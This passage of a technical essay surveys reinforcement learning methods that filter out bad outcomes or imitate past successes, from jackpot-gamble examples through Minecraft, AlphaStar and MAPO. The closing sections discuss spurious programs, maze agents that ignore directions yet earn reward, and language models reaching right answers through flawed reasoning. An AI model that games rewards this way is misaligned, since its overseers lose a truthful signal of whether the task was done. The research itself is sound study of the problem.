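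The guarantee applies to success as the designer defines it. If success in the jackpot gamble means a return above 5, only jackpots count, and the agent learns to gamble every time. Russo shows the same risk with 100 actions. One reliably gives a reward of around 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable action passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so the filter strongly favours the right action. At 0.99, the rates are about 1.5% and 6%, and imitating the actions that pass makes the policy slightly worse than choosing at random.

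The agent can avoid this problem by scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labelling each attempt a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The chance of a success label then equals the average scaled return, so the guarantee applies to the real objective. In the jackpot gamble, dividing returns by 10 gives the safe action a 10% chance of a success label and the risky action 5% overall, so imitation favours the safe action by two to one. In the disaster gamble, the rates are 96.9% and 95%. Imitation still favours the better action, but learning is slow because scaling to fit one huge loss leaves the two rates close together.

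Buffers that keep only the best attempts raise the return needed for entry as training continues. In the jackpot gamble, a buffer for the ten highest returns would soon contain ten jackpots and no safe choices. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge that if two actions succeed with probabilities *p* and slightly more than *p*, successes from both fill their own top-ten buffer, and the agent can't learn from them which action is better. Training several diverse agents makes it more likely that one learns the better action, but does not correct the buffer.

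### Asking for a high return

Some methods apply the filter when they use a trained model. A Decision Transformer, for instance, is trained on a fixed set of recorded trajectories to predict the next action from the preceding events and the return still to come. The operator then specifies a high return and takes the actions the model predicts. The model has learned which actions preceded high returns, whether or not those actions caused them.

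Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this on a game with one safe action and two gambles. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble also pays 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average to −2.5. If the recorded player chose all three actions equally often, a third of the attempts that returned exactly 1 used this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

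This is consistent with Russo's guarantee, because imitating the attempts that returned 1 does raise the chance of getting 1 again. If the agent collected new attempts and repeated the process, its chance of gambling would keep falling, from 1 in 3 to 1 in 5, then 1 in 9 and so on. The model in this test learns from fixed data, so it improves only once and its chance of gambling stays at 1 in 3.

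The same thing happened in a simplified version of the puzzle game *2048*, where new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The return-conditioned model won about 60% of its games, and increasing the data from 5% of the 5 million recorded steps to all of them did not help. Paster and colleagues then trained a model on average returns using their method, ESPER, which sorts attempts into groups that reflect how the agent played and labels each attempt with its group's average return. To keep luck out of the groups, a second network is trained to predict the environment's next state, and ESPER penalises any grouping that improves its predictions. With these labels, the model won about 80% of its games.

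ESPER depends on how well that separation works. If a group still contains mainly lucky attempts, its average return will be too high. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) criticises ESPER for this, arguing that the learned groups can still carry information about chance events the agent cannot reproduce.

### Averaging before filtering

A more direct remedy is to estimate each action's average return under the current policy, its Q-value Q(s, a), before filtering. In the jackpot gamble, the risky action's Q-value is 0.5 even when it has just produced a reward of 10. Its exact advantage, Q − V, is negative whenever the policy sometimes chooses the safe action, so the filter drops every gamble, including the wins. Only the safe action passes, so the size of the weights no longer matters.

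Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) prove in *Critic Regularized Regression* that this kind of filter improves the policy. The proof assumes a separate table entry for each state-action pair and exact values for the environment as estimated from the data.

1. In each state, keep only the recorded actions with Q(s, a) ≥ V(s). At least one always passes, since V is an average of the Q-values and can't exceed all of them.
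2. Build a new policy that chooses only among the kept actions. Whatever their relative weights, their average Q is at least V.
3. An agent that uses the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards therefore expects at least V from every state.
4. The same argument applies at the next state, and the one after that. Using the new policy throughout is therefore at least as good as the old one from every state.

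The second step of the argument fails when a return is unusually good, because R can be above V on one occasion even if the action's average return is below V. The proof is also limited in practice because the new policy can use only actions that appear in the data, and these may not include the best one.

Critic Regularized Regression applies this filter to learning from a fixed dataset. Its critic network estimates Q from one step at a time, using the immediate reward plus its own estimate for the next state, so many recorded outcomes contribute to each estimate. The method estimates V by averaging the Q-values of four actions sampled from the current policy. It then imitates a recorded action only if its Q-value exceeds this average. A softer version keeps every action but weights it by exp(advantage), up to a limit of 20.

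When outcomes depend on chance, a filter must average over them. Wang, Novikov and colleagues give the example of a choice between a coin flip with a reward of 0 or 1 and an action that always gives 0.9. Two-thirds of the recorded choices are coin flips. An equal-weight filter that uses single returns keeps the winning half of the flips and all of the 0.9 choices. Each makes up a third of the data, so the trained policy chooses both actions equally often. Exponential weights on single returns favour the coin flip at any setting. An accurate critic values the coin flip at its average of 0.5, so it favours the action that always gives 0.9.

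### What an inaccurate critic lets through

The proof no longer applies once the critic learns from limited data. Suppose it estimates the value of each risky action by averaging 20 tries. The jackpot gamble has a 26% chance of producing at least two jackpots, which would make the risky action seem at least as good as the safe one. The disaster gamble has a 36% chance of producing no disasters, which would make the estimate 2. After 100 tries, the chance of a misleading average falls to about 3% in the jackpot gamble but is still 26% in the disaster gamble. Rare, severe losses are the hardest for a critic to learn, and a filter based on its estimates will keep the actions that cause them.

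The critic also has to estimate V, and averaging only a few sampled actions can make that estimate too low by chance, which lets bad actions through the filter. Wang, Novikov and colleagues tested a stricter filter that requires an action to beat the best of the four samples. The table shows average scores on simulated-robot tasks, with plain imitation of all the data for comparison.

| Task | Plain imitation | Filter: above the average | Filter: above the best sample | Exponential weights |
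|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 386 | 860 | 858 | 664 |
| Walker, standing | 386 | 881 | 929 | 797 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 412 | 226 | 586 |
| Humanoid, corridor | 220 | 484 | 245 | 918 |

Strict filters did well on simple tasks, where a small amount of good data is enough. On the humanoid running task, the ordinary filter kept about 10 to 12% of the recorded actions and the stricter one 2 to 5%, which was probably too few to learn from. Exponential weighting did better there because it still used the rest of the data.

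Wang, Novikov and colleagues found that the filter kept more recorded actions as the policy improved, even though fewer actions should beat a better policy. They attribute this to the critic's estimates for later states, which rise as the policy improves and inflate the values of poor recorded actions. The agent may then copy more bad actions late in training. The scores in the table come from the best saved version in each run, so they would not show any resulting decline in performance.

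Later work confirms that the method depends heavily on its critic. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that performance fell by 20.8% without double Q-learning, which uses two critics to limit overestimation, and by 16.5% without layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. However, Paster and colleagues point out that simulated-robot tasks of this kind are almost deterministic, so these benchmarks provide little evidence about how the method performs when outcomes depend on chance.

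### A shorter lower bound

Tang (2020), in *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning*, combines the original self-imitation idea with a critic. The agent adds up the actual rewards for *n* steps and then uses the critic's estimate for the rest:

L = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Here γ is the discount factor. If L is above the current estimate for the first action, the agent raises that estimate. Otherwise, it leaves the estimate unchanged. The original method is the case in which *n* covers the whole attempt. A shorter *n* lets the agent learn from unfinished attempts and lets L rise as the critic learns about better policies.

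The critic's estimate also replaces luck after step *n* with an average, but luck in the first *n* steps remains. The jackpot gamble lasts one step, so L is still 10 after a win for any *n*. A single lucky L can still exceed the best policy's average return. Tang notes that using single returns introduces a bias when their variance is high, and expects a smaller *n* to remove only part of that bias.

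The theory describes a trade-off between bias and speed. It mixes ordinary one-step updates with *n*-step updates. A share α of the *n*-step updates can move an estimate up or down, and the rest can only raise it. If β is the overall share of *n*-step updates, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most

(1 − β)γ + (1 − α)β + αβγⁿ

With γ = 0.99, one-step updates alone take up to 69 rounds to halve the error. With n = 5 and α = β = 0.5, the maximum falls to 40 rounds. But the estimates can then settle above the current policy's true values, though never above what the best policy could achieve. This bound assumes average returns, so a single lucky return can still push an estimate past it.

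The formula also shows that the faster rate comes from *n*-step updates that can either raise or lower an estimate. If every *n*-step update can only raise it, α is zero and the guaranteed rate is slower than with one-step updates alone. Tang's main agent used this mix, adding upward-only five-step updates to the one-step algorithm TD3. It still learned faster in most tests, so the formula does not explain the gain.

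| Task | TD3 | TD3 with full-return self-imitation | TD3 with five-step self-imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 274 | 320 | 642 |
| Walker, standing | 487 | 748 | 979 |
| Walker, walking | 793 | 398 | 731 |
| Ant | 3,968 | 3,787 | 4,123 |

The gains were smaller with DDPG, an older algorithm that already overestimates values. Tang suggests that raising them further is therefore more likely to do harm. The TD3 and DDPG benchmarks were all deterministic, so they tested the effect of the shorter bound but not its resistance to lucky returns.

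### Forgiving a teammate's mistakes

Ignoring bad outcomes can be useful when several agents are learning to work together. In the climbing game, two agents each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same reward. They get 11 if both choose *a*, 7 if both choose *b*, and −30 if one chooses *a* and the other *b*. A third action avoids this penalty but gives a lower reward. Early in training, an agent that tries *a* will often receive −30 because its teammate is still experimenting, and it may give up on the best action.

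*An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) proposed an optimistic rule in which an agent raises its estimate of an action after a good result but never lowers it. If rewards are deterministic, the agent learns the best result each action can achieve with a cooperative teammate. *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2007) relaxed the rule by using two learning rates, α for results better than expected and a smaller β for worse ones. The paper compared the methods over 3,000 trials, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The table gives the share of trials that ended with the best joint choice.

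| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 12.1% | 64% |
| Optimistic Q-learning | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The penalty game has two equally good solutions, and agents that choose different ones lose 100. Optimistic agents ignore that loss, so nothing leads them to settle on the same solution, and they match only about half the time. Making the agents respond even slightly to bad outcomes was enough to fix this.

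An agent that sees only its own action and reward can't tell a teammate's mistake from bad luck, as Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) explain in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. In one version of the climbing game, two agents that both choose *b* get either 14 or 0, with equal chance. The average is 7, but an optimistic agent records 14 and prefers *b* to a reliable reward of 11.

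Hysteretic learning reduces this error without removing it. With β a tenth of α and a teammate that keeps choosing *b*, the upward and downward updates balance when the estimate is about 12.7, still above 11. With the same settings, the agent would estimate the risky action's value at about 3.4 in the jackpot gamble and 1.8 in the disaster gamble, so it would gamble in both. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes hysteretic learners drifting towards worse policies when random rewards are misleading. It also describes lenient learning, in which agents ignore most bad outcomes at first and gradually start to average over all outcomes. This gives teammates time to improve before the agent judges an action by its average result.

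In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the optimistic rule to PPO by setting every negative advantage to zero. They trained their agents on fresh data and kept PPO's usual limit on policy changes. The agents did better than strong alternatives on 13 of 19 cooperative tasks and matched them on the rest. Zhao and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy stays optimal under this update, but the proof assumes exact advantages and doesn't cover an agent that estimates them from single outcomes. In the jackpot gamble, if such an agent had even a small chance of gambling, it would eventually hit a jackpot, and the update would pull its policy away from the safe action.

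They also propose a version that multiplies negative advantages by a number η between 0 and 1 instead of removing them. Values closer to 0 worked better in their tests, but they left random rewards to future work. An agent that learns from single outcomes would need an η of at least 0.47 to play safe in the jackpot gamble, and at least 0.61 in the disaster gamble.

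## Discarding negative advantages to protect a pretrained Minecraft agent

An agent first trained to copy people starts reinforcement learning with useful habits, which further training can destroy. Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, used a positive-advantage filter to preserve those habits. Their agent played *ObtainDiamond*, a Minecraft task in which the player starts on a random map with no items and has 15 minutes to mine a diamond. The player must first craft a series of tools ending with an iron pickaxe, and earns a reward for each new item. The paper lists rewards of 1, 2, 4, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, so each late item is worth about as much as all the earlier ones combined.

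The task came from a competition that allowed 8 million frames of play, or about 440 full-length games. Entrants could also use recordings of human play with more than 60 million actions.

### A copied policy and a new critic

Scheller and colleagues first trained the policy to predict what people did in the recordings. The resulting agent averaged 16.2 points per game, compared with 1,004 for the people. Because the agent and the people played so differently, the researchers trained the critic, which estimates value, on the agent's own games instead of the recordings.

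They then continued training with IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that can learn from stale experience, and the average score fell to 2.9. The agent collected the early items more often than before, but the score fell because it collected the later items, which carry most of the reward, much less often.

One suspected cause was error in the critic's predictions. The copied policy's returns varied widely from game to game, which made them hard to predict, and an overestimate can give a good action a negative advantage. Suppose that digging for stone in some state earns 20 points on average, but a few high-scoring games have led the critic to expect 40. If the agent digs and earns 25, the result is better than average, but the advantage is −15, so the update makes digging less likely. Several such updates could remove a behavior that the agent would struggle to relearn in 8 million frames.

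### The clipped update

To prevent this, Scheller and colleagues set every negative advantage to zero, which they call advantage clipping. The gradient of the policy loss for one step becomes

−ρ · ∇ log π(a|s) · max(r + γv′ − V(s), 0)

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor and V(s) is the critic's estimate. The V-trace target v′ estimates the return from the next state. It starts from the critic's estimate for that state and corrects it using the rewards that followed. Later corrections count for less if the current policy is unlikely to repeat the stored actions.

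The factor ρ is a truncated importance ratio, min(1, π(a|s)/μ(a|s)), where μ is the policy that chose the action. An action that is now five times as likely as before has a weight of 1, and one that is now a tenth as likely has a weight of 0.1. The Minecraft update therefore gives little weight to an old success that the agent has almost stopped repeating, unlike self-imitation learning, which omits this ratio.

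With clipping, the dig that earned 25 points doesn't change the policy. But the filter doesn't help when the critic's estimate is too low. If the critic expects only 10 points, a poor dig that earns 15 has an advantage of +5 and becomes more likely, although an accurate critic would give it −5. Clipping applies only to the policy, so the critic still learns from good and bad results and can correct estimates that are too high or too low.

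### What each addition contributed

Scheller and colleagues added their changes one at a time, starting with replay. The competition hardware could run only five games in parallel, so fresh frames were few and similar to one another. They tried five ratios of stored to fresh samples, and 15 to 1 worked best, which means 60 samples in a batch of 64 were stored ones.

The second change gave the critic its own network, so its errors no longer altered the layers the policy used. Only the critic trained for the first 500,000 frames. The researchers then tested clipping and CLEAR, a penalty for drifting from past behaviour, separately and together. Each row of the table covers three training runs, with 100 test games per run. The spread is the standard deviation.

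| Training | Mean score and spread | Best run | Highest single game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.2 ± 4.1 | 20.2 | 163 |
| Plain IMPALA | 2.9 ± 2.0 | 4.8 | 35 |
| With replay | 9.6 ± 0.7 | 10.5 | 67 |
| With replay and a separate critic | 15.7 ± 3.2 | 20.0 | 99 |
| The same, plus clipping | 27.1 ± 4.6 | 33.6 | 163 |
| The same, plus CLEAR instead | 37.5 ± 4.3 | 41.8 | 163 |
| The same, plus both | 39.9 ± 8.1 | 47.9 | 163 |

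Replay and a separate critic only brought the agent back to about where imitation had left it. Clipping then added 11.4 points, more than twice the spread in either set of runs. CLEAR added 21.8 points without any filter. With CLEAR in place, clipping added only 2.4 points, much less than the spread of 8.1 over three runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clipping helps an agent with no other protection, but little evidence that it adds anything to a drift penalty.

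The highest single-game score never rose above the pretrained agent's 163 points. Scheller and colleagues take this as a sign that clipping counteracts forgetting, since the same agent without clipping or CLEAR reached only 99. The unchanged maximum also suggests that average scores rose because the agent reached familiar stages more often, rather than new ones. A filter that only reinforces actions the agent already tries would likely have this effect, but the agents with CLEAR had the same highest score.

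The results also do not show why clipping helped. Clipping removes the mistaken penalties that Scheller and colleagues feared, but it also removes deserved ones and reduces the total change to the policy. A lower learning rate might have slowed the forgetting too, but they report no test of one. They did not measure how often the critic was wrong. Since most samples in each batch were old, part of the benefit may have come from ignoring stale failures, which can also destabilise language models. A run that clipped only the stored samples would have helped to separate these explanations.

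### Why the drift penalty helped more

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, designed CLEAR for agents that learn several tasks in turn and tend to forget the earlier ones. The buffer stores the action probabilities and value estimate that the agent had at each step. When the agent replays a step, it incurs two extra losses:

policy cloning = Σ μ(a|s) log(μ(a|s) / π(a|s)), summed over the actions

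value cloning = (V(s) − the stored value estimate)²

The first loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old policy to the new one, which is zero when they match. Suppose the old policy chose each of two actions half the time, and the new one chooses the first action only 5% of the time. The loss is 0.83, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Swapping the two policies in the formula would cap the loss at 0.69 in this example. Rolnick and colleagues chose the old-to-new direction so that the new policy would keep some probability on every action the old one took.

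Unlike the clipped update, this penalty doesn't use the advantage, so a bad value estimate can't cancel or reverse it. It also grows stronger as the agent forgets. In the example, the importance ratio for the first action is 0.1, so the clipped update has a tenth of its normal strength. The cloning loss raises the action's score in proportion to the gap between the old and new probabilities, which is 0.45. Rolnick and colleagues and Scheller and colleagues both weighted the policy-cloning loss by 0.01 and the value-cloning loss by 0.005.

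In the original tests, an agent cycled through three tasks in a simulated 3D world. The table shows its average reward over all of training, so periods of forgetting lower the score.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in turn, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| Tasks in turn, replay without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| Tasks in turn, replay with cloning | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
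| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |

Replay accounted for most of the improvement here, and cloning added a little. But in Minecraft, cloning more than doubled the score of an agent that already used replay. One likely reason is that the 3D agent had practised every task at length, so its buffer held plenty of useful experience from each. The Minecraft agent seldom reached the later stages, so ordinary replay gave it few successes there to learn from.

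*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) explains this kind of forgetting more fully. It divides a task into states near the start, which the agent visits constantly, and later states, which it can reach only by first doing well. Early in fine-tuning, nearly all updates come from the states near the start. The same network also controls behaviour in the later states, so those updates can degrade skills the agent isn't practising. Discarding negative advantages can't fully prevent this, because updates from positive advantages near the start also change the shared network.

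They tested the idea on *NetHack*, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The pretrained policy, which was trained to imitate a rule-based expert, scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. Adding a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained policy in the states the agent visited during fine-tuning raised the score to over 10,000.

The penalty's effect depends on which states it is applied to. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game. A penalty on currently visited states failed because it also made the agent copy the pretrained policy in early rooms that pretraining had not covered. A penalty on stored states from pretraining worked, and its benefit appeared after about 20 million steps, when the agent began to enter Room 7.

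CLEAR uses states from the agent's own past play and compares the agent with earlier versions of itself. The agent can keep improving because better behaviour makes up a growing share of the buffer. Rolnick and colleagues kept a random sample of all past experience, so early skills stayed represented. But the Minecraft buffer overwrote its oldest entries, so the penalty could stop protecting a skill once the examples from before the skill was lost had been overwritten. The penalty also preserves bad habits. Rolnick and colleagues warn that any method of preventing forgetting could do harm if, for example, the available actions change during training.

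### AlphaStar's upgoing update

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) faced a similar problem on a much larger scale in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their agent, AlphaStar, learned the strategy game *StarCraft II* by copying human games and then playing against other agents, and it eventually ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official ladder. The team trained it on each batch of experience twice, so the data were less stale than in Minecraft.

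A game of *StarCraft II* can involve thousands of actions, with a single reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end. A good early move may therefore look bad because the agent blundered later. The upgoing update deals with this by changing the return:

- If the next action looks at least as good as the agent expected, Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁.
- If the next action looks worse than expected, Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁).

AlphaStar estimates the next action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the state that follows. The update uses G − V(s) as the advantage, with an importance ratio truncated at 1.

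Suppose the agent's estimated return is 0.2 and a strong move raises it to 0.5. The agent then blunders, which lowers the estimate to −0.6, and goes on to lose. With the full return of −1, the strong move has an advantage of −1.2. The upgoing return stops before the blunder, so the strong move's advantage is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. The blunder still has a negative advantage (−1.1 if the return stops at the next state), so the upgoing update, unlike clipping, can make a bad action less likely. It also keeps later mistakes from counting against good actions, provided that the critic's estimates reflect those mistakes.

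Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the algorithm against a fixed set of opponents, on one map and with one pairing of races. With V-trace alone, the agent won 49% of its games. Switching to TD(λ) to train the value estimate raised this to 73%, and adding the upgoing update raised it to 82%. The upgoing update ran alongside the ordinary one, through which the agent still learned from every failure. The nine-point gain therefore measures the benefit of adding an optimistic update, not the effect of ignoring negative advantages altogether.

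AlphaStar also had a KL penalty for departing from the policy it had learned from people. In a separate test, the human-trained agent was rated 936 Elo (higher is stronger). Reinforcement learning raised this to only 1,020 without the penalty, but to 1,400 with it. Ratings and win rates aren't directly comparable, so these tests don't show whether the penalty or the upgoing update helped more. As in Minecraft, reinforcement learning made far better use of human play when something kept the agent close to it.

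### Clipping fresh experience

Jesson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU to the Rescue*, applied the same clip to an agent with no pretrained skills to protect and no buffer of old attempts, so any benefit must have another source. They started from A3C, a close relative of A2C, and also added dropout and spectral normalisation. Dropout randomly disables network units, which varies the policy and so encourages exploration. Spectral normalisation limits how sharply the critic's estimate can change between similar states.

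They also asked what an agent optimises when it ignores negative advantages. Their theorem assumes non-negative rewards and a technical condition on the policy's gradient. Under these assumptions, the clipped update increases a quantity v\* that satisfies

v\*(s) ≤ v(s) + C(s)

where v(s) is the true value of the state under the current policy. The extra term C(s) is the average of max(γv(s′) − v(s), 0) over the possible next states s′. In other words, it is the average rise in value from one state to the next, with every fall counted as zero.

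The extra term matters because v\* can rise even if v doesn't. Suppose a state is worth 5, with no immediate reward and no discount. If the policy always leads to another state worth 5, C is 0. If it leads to states worth 8 and 2 with equal probability, the average is still 5, but C is 1.5. In theory, an agent could therefore learn to produce large swings in value instead of high value. Without discounting, C is at most half the average absolute change in value, so Jesson and colleagues limit how sharply the critic's estimates can change. They saw little sign of the problem in practice, even without that limit.

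Like the proof for optimistic multi-agent learning, the theorem assumes exact advantages, so it doesn't cover the algorithm used in practice, which clips advantages estimated from sampled rewards.

On the MuJoCo simulated-robot tasks, the full method beat PPO, A3C, SAC and TD3 on the median score and the average of the middle half of scores, though SAC and TD3 had higher overall means. The two changes that hurt performance most were removing the clip and updating on all possible actions at once instead of only the action the agent took.

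The Minecraft experiment left open whether clipping helped only by making updates smaller. Jesson and colleagues' results bear on this question because they tuned the settings separately for each version. If smaller updates were the only benefit, the unclipped version could have matched the clipped one with a lower learning rate. Instead, tuning gave the unclipped version a learning rate almost four times as high, and it still did worse. The tuned versions also differed in how often they reused data. For each batch of 2,048 steps, the clipped version made 288 small updates and the unclipped one made five large ones. The comparison therefore shows which version worked better with its own tuned settings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

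The clipped method did not outperform PPO in every setting. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, it did better than PPO on eight games, about the same on five and worse on three. With 2,048 copies of the robot tasks running in parallel, it trailed PPO overall, losing on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, though it won on four of the nine tasks and tied on two. Spectral normalisation also hurt performance in this setting. Jesson and colleagues suggest that data from so many copies already gave the critic reliable estimates, so the extra constraint hindered it.

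## Storing only programs that gave the right answer

A Minecraft agent can earn the reward for an iron pickaxe only by making one, but in other tasks an attempt can earn the full reward without doing what the designers wanted. Liang and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a model to answer questions about tables. The model reads a question, such as which player scored the most points, and writes a short program that looks up the answer. The training data contain the right answers but no programs, so a program earns a reward of 1 if its output matches the answer and 0 otherwise.

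A program can give the right answer by coincidence. If the question is "what is two times two", the program 2+2 gets the full reward. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives a more realistic example, a medal table in which the United States comes first in gold medals, silver medals and overall rank. If the question is which nation won the most silver medals, a program that looks up the nation with the most gold medals also returns the right answer. Researchers call such programs spurious. Unlike the lucky wins in the jackpot gamble, a spurious program gives the same answer on the same table every time, so averaging over repeated runs would not expose it.

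### How MAPO uses its buffer

Memory Augmented Policy Optimization (MAPO), the method that Liang and colleagues developed, keeps a separate buffer of successful programs for each question. Write π(a) for the probability that the current policy gives to program *a*, and π_B for the total probability of all the programs in the buffer. The expected return for the question then splits into two parts:

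expected return = π_B × (average reward inside the buffer) + (1 − π_B) × (average reward outside it)

Each average weights programs by their current probabilities, rescaled to sum to one within that part. The policy gradient splits in the same way, so training proceeds as follows:

1. Search for new programs and add any that return the right answer to the buffer.
2. Draw a program from the buffer, in proportion to its current probability, and give its update a weight of π_B.
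3. Draw a fresh program from the whole policy. If it is already in the buffer, discard it. Otherwise, give its update a weight of 1 − π_B.
4. Multiply each update by the program's reward and apply it.

Suppose the buffer holds two programs, a sound one to which the policy assigns probability 0.09 and a spurious one to which it assigns 0.01. Then π_B is 0.1, and step 2 draws the sound program nine times out of ten.

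This update has the same average as the ordinary policy gradient but varies less from sample to sample. It uses the current policy's probabilities, so the old policy's don't have to be recorded. The stored rewards stay valid because a program always gives the same output on the same table. Leaving failures out of the buffer does not change the update, since their reward of 0 gives them no weight.

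An untrained policy gives successful programs almost no probability, so π_B is close to zero and the model barely learns from them. Liang and colleagues solved this cold-start problem by setting a minimum weight α and replacing π_B with max(π_B, α). If π_B is 0.001 and α is 0.1, the stored successes count a hundred times as much as they otherwise would. The minimum biases the update, but it stops applying once π_B exceeds α. In their experiments, the share of questions it affected fell towards zero by the end of training.

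MAPO must also find correct programs to store. Its search keeps a compact record of the partial programs it has fully explored, so it never tries the same program twice. Before training, Liang and colleagues ran this search with a random policy, generating 50,000 programs per question on one benchmark and 1,000 on the other.

### Weighting the stored programs

A simpler method would train the model to imitate every stored success equally, giving both programs in the example above a target probability of 0.5. One step of equal imitation raises the spurious program's score by 0.49 and the sound program's by 0.41, times the step size, so the gap between them narrows. The expected-return update raises the spurious program's score by 0.009 and the sound program's by 0.081, times the step size, so the gap widens.

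MAPO therefore reinforces whichever stored program already has the higher probability under the policy. If the spurious program had started with the higher probability, MAPO would have favored it instead. The sound program can be expected to lead, partly because a single network answers all the questions. A rule such as "for most silver medals, sort by silver" succeeds on many tables and is reinforced by each, while sorting by gold succeeds only where the two columns happen to agree.

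The table shows accuracy on the development sets of two benchmarks, averaged over five runs. WikiTableQuestions has 18,496 questions about tables from Wikipedia, and WikiSQL has about 80,000 simpler ones.

| Training method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, no buffer | under 10% | under 10% |
| Equal imitation of stored successes | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| Marginal likelihood | 39.7% | 70.7% |
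| MAPO | 42.3% | 72.2% |
| MAPO without the minimum weight | under 10% | under 10% |
| MAPO without the systematic search | under 10% | under 10% |

Marginal likelihood weights the programs for one question as MAPO does, but gives every question the same total weight. Its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions is about halfway between that of equal imitation and that of MAPO. The rest of MAPO's advantage may come from the weight π_B, which largely removes a question's influence on training if the model assigns low probability to all its stored programs. That would help if the only stored program were spurious. Liang and colleagues blame spurious programs for the weakness of equal imitation, although accuracy alone doesn't show how many spurious programs each model learned.

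On the WikiTableQuestions test set, MAPO averaged 43.1%, close to the previous best of 43.7%. The headline score of 46.3% came from combining ten models. On WikiSQL, MAPO averaged 72.1%, and ten combined models reached 74.9%. Several earlier systems trained on correct programs scored below 74.9%, though the best of them reached 78.5%.

The buffer never removes a successful program, even a spurious one. If a spurious program is the only one in a question's buffer, the minimum weight guarantees that the model keeps training on that program until π_B passes the minimum.

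### Learning to discount accidental successes

Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of success without any human labels. They reasoned that training on a spurious program should make the model worse at questions it has not seen. Their method, Meta Reward-Learning (MeRL), scores each success with a weighted sum of features, such as the program's length and how well it matches the names in the question. Failures still score 0. The method learns the feature weights during training:

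1. Update the policy once, using the current scores as rewards.
2. Measure how much probability the updated policy gives to programs that correctly answer a separate set of validation questions.
3. Change the feature weights in the direction that would have made this probability higher, then repeat.

A second version searches for good feature weights by training a policy many times, each time with different weights. Both versions start from a larger buffer. Agarwal and colleagues found that equal imitation discovers more varied successes than MAPO, so they filled the buffer with equal imitation and then used MAPO to choose among the results.

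They also directly tested the harm from accidental success. An agent in a maze receives written directions to a goal and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it, even if it ignores the directions. They gave the agent a fixed buffer containing the correct path for each maze, then added paths that reached the goal some other way. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL | Maze |
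|---|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| MAPO with the larger buffer | 43.3% | 74.2% | – |
| Learned reward, repeated training | 43.8% | 74.2% | 72.3% |
| Learned reward, MeRL | 44.1% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| MAPO with correct paths only | – | – | 92.6% |

Every maze agent scored about 100% on its training mazes, so the problem did not show up in the training return. The accidental successes lowered accuracy on new mazes by 22.8 points, and MeRL recovered only 4.7 of them. MeRL scored higher on the validation mazes, at 83.0%, because it had tuned its reward on them. On the table questions, adding the learned reward to the larger buffer gained less than a point. Using similar features to re-rank a trained model's programs worked less well, lowering accuracy by 3.0 points in one version and raising it by 0.2 in another.

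MeRL also relies on spurious programs failing on new questions. A trick that earns the reward on every question would do just as well in validation, so validation would not lead the learned reward to discount it.

### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Modern language models also reach right answers through wrong steps, for example by guessing or skipping part of an argument. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a large model to check the reasoning behind three models' correct answers to maths problems, and found flaws in 20 to 40% of those answers. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. It answered more problems correctly as training went on, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. GRPO gives every correct answer in a group the same advantage, so the updates did not favour correct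 answers with sound reasoning over those with flawed reasoning.

Replay can make this worse. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a "snowball effect" in which a model repeatedly trains on stored lucky hits and picks up their errors. In one case, models began to put invalid blocks of code into their answers to maths problems, which the researchers traced to high-entropy answers in the buffer. They had found that sound reasoning tends to have lower entropy, so for each question their method replays the stored answer with the lowest entropy under the current policy. Like MAPO, this favours successes that the model is already likely to produce, and it would also favour a faulty method that the model had come to use with confidence.

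### Weak tests and tampered tests

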